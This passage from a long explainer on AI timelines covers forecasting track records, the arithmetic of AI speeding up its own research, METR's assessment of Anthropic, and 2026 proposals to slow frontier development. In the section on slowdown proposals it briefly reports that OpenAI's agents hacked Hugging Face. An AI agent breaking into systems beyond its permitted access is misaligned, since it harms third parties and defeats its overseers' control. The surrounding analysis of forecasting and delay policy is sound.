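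AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second test, using the predictors' ages. If everybody expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. The law may still hold for mind uploading, the technology Maes asked about, because uploading offers personal survival more directly than human-level AI does. For AI in general, these tests give no sign that people choose dates because they hope to escape death.

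### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find signs of a different habit, that of predicting AI in about twenty years. Such a forecast makes the forecaster's work seem important, yet nobody can prove it wrong until late in the forecaster's career. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 34% put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably shared the faults of the old ones.

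Both conclusions ran into trouble. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a column in the spreadsheet. It recorded how somebody had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert, so Kurzweil and Good were each on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong counted again using four groups:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
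|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People working on AGI chose the conventional range twice as often as other AI researchers, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, and AI Impacts thinks this kind of self-selection could make experts' dates decades too early. Karnofsky compares relying on AI researchers for dates to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. The database also drew heavily on a few sources. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in one version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists and a single series of interviews.

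The comparison with failed predictions contains a subtler mistake: failed predictions will be shorter than average even if forecasters' habits never change. AI Impacts explains this with an invented example much like the following. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If AI has not arrived by 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. So if the failures look just like the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found, recent forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones.

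AI Impacts then compared old and new predictions. Those made before 2000 were very similar to those made after, which supports the sceptics, because people who were learning from events would probably have changed their answers. But all six predictions from before 1980 were for waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the pioneers seem to have been unusually optimistic.

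The spreadsheet error does not affect Armstrong and Sotala's other argument. People become good judges through repeated tasks with quick feedback, and forecasters of human-level AI get neither. Forecasts are more reliable when the work needs only steady effort and money, which they call "grind", than when it depends on a new insight. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such problems. Insights are as unpredictable as Armstrong and Sotala thought, but an insight can also come early, as it did when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026.

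### How often such changes happen

Another reason for doubt is the base rate, meaning how often something happens in comparable cases. Very few centuries have contained a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, so this one probably won't either.

Karnofsky considered an extreme version of such predictions, the claim that this is the most important century of all. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance for this century at 15 to 30%.

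Karnofsky replied that this century is not a random one. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and programmable computers have existed for less than one. If there is a 10% chance that people will found a lasting galactic civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important, which is already at the top of the sceptic's range. He accepts that his own figure is still about a hundred times higher, and that evidence about AI has to justify the difference.

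The claim that AI will upend civilisation is more modest than the claim that this is the most important century, since more than one century can contain a revolution. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are two in roughly 12,000 years, or one every 60 centuries. Counting only from the start of industrialisation gives one in fewer than three centuries. The base rate per century is therefore either under 2% or over a third, and we cannot tell from history which starting point is right.

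A more careful approach starts in 1956, when researchers began trying to build AI. In an invented example, the chance of success is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 after one failure, 1 in 102 after two, and so on. After 65 years of failure, the chance is 1 in 165 for the next year and about 8% for the next fifteen years. A thousand years of failure would have cut the fifteen-year chance to little more than 1%. Sixty-five years without success is therefore only mild evidence against success soon.

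An Open Philanthropy report that Karnofsky cites applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning in 2021, counting researchers and computing power as well as years. Its best estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35% for 2100. The calculation deliberately excludes everything people know about how well AI works. Even so, it implies that a child born this year has roughly a one-in-five chance of living to see AGI, compared with the four in five implied by the expert panel's answers in spring 2026.

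The evidence from economic history is also mixed. Growth has stayed at a few per cent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky thought this a good reason to doubt dates before 2036. But growth has accelerated over thousands of years, and a model that extends the acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The model's author advises against taking those dates literally, because it does not fully account for a change as sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

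Karnofsky mainly objects to scepticism so general that it would apply in any century. If AI does upend civilisation, people who dismiss every wild claim are sure to fail to see it coming, and it may happen before a field of experts has formed. He would rather run some risk of deluding himself. But somebody who expects the Last Judgement next year could say the same. Karnofsky's argument gives sceptics a good reason to examine the evidence about AI, but not to believe the predictions unless they find that evidence persuasive.

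### Recent forecasts

Forecasts from the past two years have been wrong in both directions. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*. Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as it predicted, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its story reaches superintelligence about 33 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, superintelligence would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months and arrive around the end of 2028. The forecast would then be 11 to 18 months too early, whereas Simon's is already four decades late.

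The average covers large differences between the individual predictions:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- A valuation of $500 billion came in October 2025 instead of June.

The forecasters graded their own work, and the result depends on how they average the grades. The mean rises from about 65% to 75% if each prediction, rather than each category, gets equal weight. Participants in a separate forecasting survey made similar mistakes in the same year. They expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. Their forecast of the leading AI companies' revenue was about half the actual figure.

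Other forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. By 8 May, a new model had achieved more than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of December, and had passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours. This was one model on one set of software tasks, but AI researchers' 2023 forecasts had also greatly underestimated progress in mathematics.

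None of this shows whether anyone can forecast AGI itself. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and checking this takes many settled forecasts. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of settled forecasts a basic weakness of the field. A good record of forecasting test scores and revenue is some evidence of skill, but it does not show that a forecaster knows how progress on tests leads to changes in society.

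### Doubting the date and doubting the event

The record of past predictions is good reason to distrust any exact year. Good moved his date by 16 years between 1962 and 1970, and recent forecasters have missed in both directions within a single year.

Failed predictions are weak evidence that the change will never come. Until someone builds a difficult machine, every deadline that passes is missed, so the list of failures looks the same whether success is five years away or five hundred. Anyone who doubts that the change will ever come needs an argument about the technology, as Shannon and Dreyfus had.

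Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that warned of a "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and assume that more progress of the same kind will produce a truly intelligent one. The robot Shakey could push a block off a platform and understood about 100 words of written English, but the methods behind such programs failed on larger problems. Today's success with code and mathematics might be another first step of that kind. So far, though, the new methods have kept working as the problems became harder, which makes a similar failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

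For a question about lifetimes, how far off the old forecasts were matters more than the fact that they were wrong. The table shows what would happen if a forecast made today for 2030 ran as late as some of the old ones already have.

| Old forecast | Date given | Years late in 2026 | 2030 plus the same delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | 48 | 2078 |
| Simon, 1965 | 1985 | 41 | 2071 |
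| Good, 1970 | 1994 | 32 | 2062 |
| Good, 1965 | 2000 | 26 | 2056 |

A 70-year-old, who can expect to live until about 2041, would miss the change in every row. A 30-year-old, who can expect to live until 2074, would see it in three of the four rows, and a newborn would see it in all of them. The delays are minimums, because the old predictions have still not clearly come true. Even so, anyone who assumes that today's forecasters are as wrong as the pioneers have been so far should expect many people now alive to see the change.

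Sarma and colleagues recommend using the forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a plausible, serious attack without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they decide in advance which events would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues would want anybody still planning for a late date to revise their assumptions if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself or did more than half of AI research.

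## Whether AI will keep speeding up its own development

People who expect upheaval within a few years and people who expect it within decades agree about much of what AI can do today, but disagree about whether the help AI gives its own developers will compound. If every improvement brings the next one sooner, ten years of progress at the old pace could take one or two years, and a forecast of 2027 or 2028 is reasonable. If the help is a single boost, however large, later progress still has to wait for chips, data centres and new ideas, and forecasts in the 2040s seem reasonable.

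Sarma and colleagues suggest a warning sign, which is AI doing more than half of AI research. Reaching that point would not settle whether AI will keep speeding up its own development, because a company can hand over more than half of its tasks to AI and still have to wait for the rest.

### The arithmetic of self-acceleration

A feedback loop does not always accelerate. Factories make machines for other factories, yet the economy has grown at a fairly steady few per cent a year. By Forethought's test, progress accelerates only if each doubling of research input takes less time than the last, even though it adds twice as much.

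Whether AI research passes this test depends on a number that researchers call r. Each time the total effort ever put into improving AI software doubles, the software's efficiency doubles r times. Efficiency here means how much AI a company gets out of a given set of chips. The total matters more than the current number of staff because today's software builds on all the earlier work, so a company that doubled its staff would not immediately double its software's efficiency.

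Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in step with efficiency. To double efficiency, the total effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, with twice the workforce to do it. The time it takes, compared with the last doubling, is:

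2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last, and twice the workforce finishes it in 89% of the time. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long. The table assumes, for illustration only, that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
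|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4.9 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 years | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and a fairly small difference in r determines whether they take three years or most of a working life.

When r is above 1, growth is explosive in the same way as in the economic models, and growth in the last row would reach its impossible end point after about four and a half years. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the threshold of 1 for fully automated research with a constant amount of computing power.

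Progress can still be fast if r is below 1, because companies keep buying chips. In the same model, if r is 0.7 and the stock of chips doubles every year, efficiency growth eventually settles at about 2.3 doublings a year. That is slightly faster than the starting pace in the table, and it lasts as long as the stock of chips keeps doubling every year.

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in research effort with past improvement in software. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means that r could be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treated three quantities as uncertain: r, the speed-up when AI first takes over all the research, and how far software is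 from its physical limits. They estimated a 60% chance that, after that takeover, more than three years of progress at the current pace would fit into one year.

The historical evidence has a serious weakness because the number of AI researchers and the size of their computers rose together, which makes it very hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. If some of the progress attributed to researchers came from bigger computers, then r with a fixed stock of chips is lower than the estimates.

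### Whether chips set the limit

Most ideas in AI research have to be tested by experiment, and experiments run on the same kind of chips as AI researchers do. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week. If it added 99,000 AI researchers but no chips, it could run at most one experiment a week for every hundred researchers, and fewer once some of the chips were used to run the AI researchers.

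The extra researchers would still be useful, because they could find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop hopeless experiments early and think harder about which to run. If that tripled the value of an average experiment, research would go three times as fast, which is a large gain but far short of a hundredfold.

More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments with the same computing power. If a model of a given quality takes half as much computing power to train, the company can test twice as many ideas at that quality. This helps much less if small experiments are a poor guide to large models, because the company's largest model will take up much of its computing power however efficient the software becomes.

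Eth and Davidson take two sources of delay seriously, the cost of experiments and the months needed to train a new system from scratch. They find possible workarounds for both and conclude that runaway progress could still happen. For example, developers can keep improving a model they have already trained instead of starting again, though this may give smaller gains.

The way to find out is to look inside a company where AI is already doing much of the work.

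### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence of that kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

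The pace estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most of Anthropic's staff could first use it. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this puts models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Someone who watches only product launches can miss a whole generation of models already in use inside the company.

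Since October 2025 the scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how test difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when models from every developer were included, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

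Based partly on evidence it could not publish, METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

Other figures agree with this one, though they also come from Anthropic. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

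Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expects from future models rather than what it has seen from current ones.

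### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. Hiring, luck, and better training methods that people thought of themselves could still have contributed. METR's guess of 80% for AI's share applies only to October 2026, because it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest.

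The most interesting rival explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced models trained this way. AI agents were then too weak to have contributed much to that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one a year later. As nostalgebraist points out, the rate of improvement at the leading edge of the whole field has not doubled twice.

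This fits METR's view of late 2025 better than its view of October 2026, when AI's share of the work had grown. It also leads to a different prediction about Anthropic. OpenAI's progress on the index was roughly linear after its change of pace, so Anthropic's should stay linear too if it has had the same one-off gain.

Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it could show a sudden jump with the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast as before. This fits the data well, so the graph need not show a single bend. METR had argued against a jump alone, and the unreleased models do make a jump alone harder to believe, as Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently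 reached twice the old one, which would be a sign of compounding. But the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise.

The redactions matter most for this question because they cover information an outsider would want when estimating r. METR saw estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe any of them in public. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is important if it is right, but the public cannot check it.

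METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the conclusions harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

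### Why a faster pace is not the same as faster staff

Lifland and colleagues reached their figure of 1.7 for AI's contribution by adding 80% of METR's extra 0.9 to the normal pace of 1. Treating the contributions as factors to multiply rather than amounts to add would give 1.67, so the result depends much more on the inputs than on this choice. If AI caused only half of the increase, the figure would be 1.45. With the share kept at 80%, it would be 1.32 if the true pace is the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models, and 2.6 if the true pace is at the top of METR's range.

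Making staff 1.7 times as productive would have a much smaller effect, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. If that figure is right, if the speed-up produced the 1.7-fold pace, and if each doubling of staff speed raises the pace by the same percentage, then a rough estimate is that each doubling raises the pace by only 16%. Making staff 1.7 times as fast would then raise it by 12%. If the model really made staff 4 times as fast, each doubling would raise the pace by about 30%.

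METR treated the polls as weak evidence, which they are, since people voted with emoji. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer choices. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's previous research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

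According to Anthropic's October securities filing, its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that does not show how much faster their research is going. A discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa applies the limit that Narayanan described for software projects to research. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, even instant code could at most double their useful output. A company that writes 45 times as much code must either have found ways to reduce the time spent on that other work or be writing a lot of code that it would not have bothered with before.

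### Longer tasks and unaided research

Tests of what AI can do without help avoid some of these difficulties. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports METR's latest results, estimates that time horizons on largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

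AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, has grown faster than people who follow it closely forecast. In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, already above what the long-run trend implied. By March she was revising it upward in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), where she also explained why the exact numbers should not be taken literally. The best model at that time had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed how long they would take a person, and was running out of tasks that the models failed.

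METR has since added longer and harder tasks, but it says in the title of its November post that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". The figure of 27 hours comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. Kinniment and colleagues also report progress on work that is harder to score, though some of it started from a much lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

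Designing an evaluation is typical of research. A researcher has to decide what is worth knowing and how to learn it, and no automatic check can measure whether they chose well. A model can therefore far outperform most engineers on a 27-hour programming task and still be little help in deciding what to work on next.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) shows a similar unevenness in daily work, based on research tasks that staff handed to AI agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 23% unaided in March and 46% in October. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

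The sample is biased because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They will learn to choose tasks the agents do well, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. They may also start assigning harder tasks, which would lower it. In its September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures like these, because research has many possible bottlenecks. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

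Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day a researcher works. Output would have quadrupled if all that work were as valuable as the researcher's own, but OpenAI did not claim that.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

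Cost may also limit how far AI can speed up its own development. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, the heaviest tenth of users used at least $7,500 a day in August, about double the level five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the list price, a few more doublings in use would make it unaffordable, unless the models become cheaper to run or the research earns enough to pay for them.

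### Ord's doubts, and the replies

The value of r could fall over time if, as Toby Ord suggested to Wiblin, progress needs rare new ideas as well as small adjustments. Small adjustments can improve a given design only so far. If AI models can find those adjustments but not the next design, r may be well above 1 for a year or two and then drop below it, so that a few quick doublings are followed by slow ones.

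His examples of the rarer kind of idea are the proposal that intelligence is a form of compression, and connectionism, the proposal that networks of simple units could learn to think. Similarly, in mathematics there are infinitely many true statements, nearly all of them dull, and nobody could have asked the questions that information theory answers before Claude Shannon invented it. Ord was impressed when AI disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related, but the question had come from a person.

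Dwarkesh Patel replies that an AI company can make a lot of progress by trying thousands of recipes, without asking deep questions. The autumn's mathematical results showed AI doing much harder work than Ord had seen in July. But they showed little about how well AI chooses questions, and METR's useless evaluations suggest that AI still had the weakness Ord described as recently as November. So Patel's reply holds only if AI learns to come up with new ideas before companies run out of untried combinations of known ones.

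Ord also suspects that models are less capable than they appear. He expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation, plus others that only a specialist would notice. He thinks companies train models to give answers that users find convincing, and that mistakes may have become less visible partly because answers have become vaguer. This is less of a problem in AI research, because researchers can test whether a training method produces a better model, however persuasive the argument for it was. But people still have to interpret ambiguous results, and a persuasive but unreliable model could easily mislead them.

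A researcher who hands a four-hour task to AI saves four hours but misses what they would have learned by doing it. Ord adds that many scientific breakthroughs come from the mind working on a problem during sleep and breaks, which nothing speeds up. If he is right, researchers will later make worse decisions because they have less experience of their own, an effect that today's productivity figures leave out. People who expect full automation can answer that this stops mattering once AI makes the decisions. Until then, it would slow AI development just when human judgement is in short supply.

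Ord does not think any of this makes the subject less urgent. Even an acceleration that fades after a year or two could make AI much more dangerous.

### What the next year could settle

The two sides expect different outcomes by the end of 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. A constant pace, even a fast one, would be evidence against compounding. The time-horizon figures in the table start at 27 hours and extend two trends for twelve months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If it returns to its 2019 to 2025 rate of a little less than two doublings a year, taken as one every seven months, it would reach about 90 hours.

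| Measurement | Autumn 2026 | If AI's help compounds | If it was mostly a one-off boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of Anthropic's index, compared with before October 2025 | About 1.9 times | Well above 2 and still rising | About 2, or falling |
| METR's time horizon at 50% success | 27 hours | More than 270 hours | Nearer 90 hours |
| Evaluations designed by AI that METR finds useful | None | A good share | Few or none |
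| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks completed unaided | 46% | Nearly all, with week-long tasks following | Gains mainly where results are easy to check |

The row on evaluations deserves more attention than it gets, because all the other rows could match the short forecasts while AI remained an excellent assistant that needs people to tell it what to try. If AI began to design research that METR's own staff wanted to use, Ord's main objection would be much weaker.

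Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would test nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI had its gain from reasoning training in 2024 and now uses agents as heavily as anyone. If agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's progress should accelerate again. If it doesn't, a late gain from reasoning training would better explain Anthropic's acceleration.

A direct estimate of r would be the best evidence. A company could publish, for each quarter, how much its software efficiency improved, how much computing power it gave to experiments and how much AI labour it used. If efficiency kept doubling in less and less time while the chips for research stayed roughly constant, computing power would not be the limit many people expect. Anthropic has at least some of these figures and has shown them to METR, but considers them too useful to competitors to publish.

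A deliberate slowdown would make all of these tests harder to interpret. If the index flattened in 2027 after companies had agreed to hold back, nobody could easily tell whether the agreement was the cause or AI could no longer keep speeding up its own development.

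## Whether it could be delayed, and what delay would mean for people now alive

Most forecasts of AI, including recent ones by Lifland and colleagues and by Christiano, assume that nobody slows it down on purpose. If governments or companies decide to slow it down, the dates will be later.

It is harder to say whether a delay would be good for people now alive. Slower progress gives researchers more time to make AI safer, which helps anyone who would otherwise die in a catastrophe. But if AI could cure diseases or slow ageing, a delay would make those treatments come too late for some people.

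### What people proposed in 2026

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

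By September some of the companies' leaders had gone further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had already paused part of its development after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

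On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The parts are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is starting with a voluntary 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could be extended.

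The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once runaway self-improvement began, it would take six more generations of Claude for AI to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

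The longest delay with an end date comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the story. Under the deal, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a name modelled on nuclear deterrence. In their announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario "Plan A" because they are recommending it, not predicting it. They published it in July and have since moved their own forecasts earlier, so the two governments may have less time to reach a deal than the story allows.

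Toby Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence with no end date. He told Wiblin that a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling reason to lift it, whereas development resumes automatically after a pause. Ord thinks humanity has not yet shown that it can build superintelligence safely, or that anyone has the legitimacy to do so.

| Proposal | What it would hold back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
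| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | No delay proposed |
| Anthropic's own measures | Use of each new frontier model in research | 14 days |
| | Training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of each new frontier model in research | 60 to 90 days |
| Plan A | Superintelligence | Ten years, from 2030 to 2040 |
| Ord's moratorium | Superintelligence | Until society decides to lift it |

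All the delays with an end date are short compared with a newborn's expected lifespan. But the average 70-year-old can expect to live until about 2041, so under Plan A they would see about one year of superintelligence instead of eleven.

### Whether anyone could enforce a delay

The main obstacle to delay is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes company leaders who increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but think none of them can risk going first. In a prisoner's dilemma, two rivals would both prefer a slow race to a fast one, yet each does better by speeding up whatever the other does. Speeding up wins the lead if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other speeds up, so both speed up.

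An agreement can solve this problem if each side can check that the other is keeping to it. Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. His favourite precedent is from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their nuclear bomber fleets. Somebody suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggests the two sides could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in a similar way. He also mentions physical inspections and chips that report their location and shut down if somebody blocks the signal.

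Chips are easier to inspect than software, which anybody can copy and hide, but harder to count than bombers, which are large. Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have taken into China. An agreement would have to cover both the chips in known data centres and those that neither government can find.

Ord's other argument is that moral norms can restrain the use of a technology. Between 1880 and 1920, he says, intellectuals of every kind discussed eugenics and generally assumed that people would use it once they knew how. Scientists have since learned how to alter human genes, yet hardly anyone is trying to create genetically superior people. This restraint doesn't require inspectors in every laboratory, because people came to think it was wrong to create such people. He would like a similar norm against research that makes an AI's reasoning impossible for people to read. Such norms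 can be powerful, but no company ever had tens of billions of dollars a year in sales from human cloning, so a norm against advanced AI would have to overcome a much stronger financial incentive.

Model theft makes it harder for a company to slow down alone. A leading developer might hope to use a six-month lead for safety work, but it loses that lead if a rival steals its model.

Chips would also accumulate during a long delay. Suppose companies stopped training larger models for five years but the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every year. The stock would end up 32 times as large, and the first company to resume could train a model far larger than any that people had learned to control. Ord accepts that this could happen, and that many developers might wait just below the permitted limit, ready to race when it was lifted. He proposes restricting the handful of companies that make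 essential chipmaking equipment. He also thinks a moratorium could become easier to maintain over time, because investors would stop paying for data centres that nobody could use.

Amodei thinks a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would do much less than Plan A, but governments would need a channel like it to agree on anything larger.

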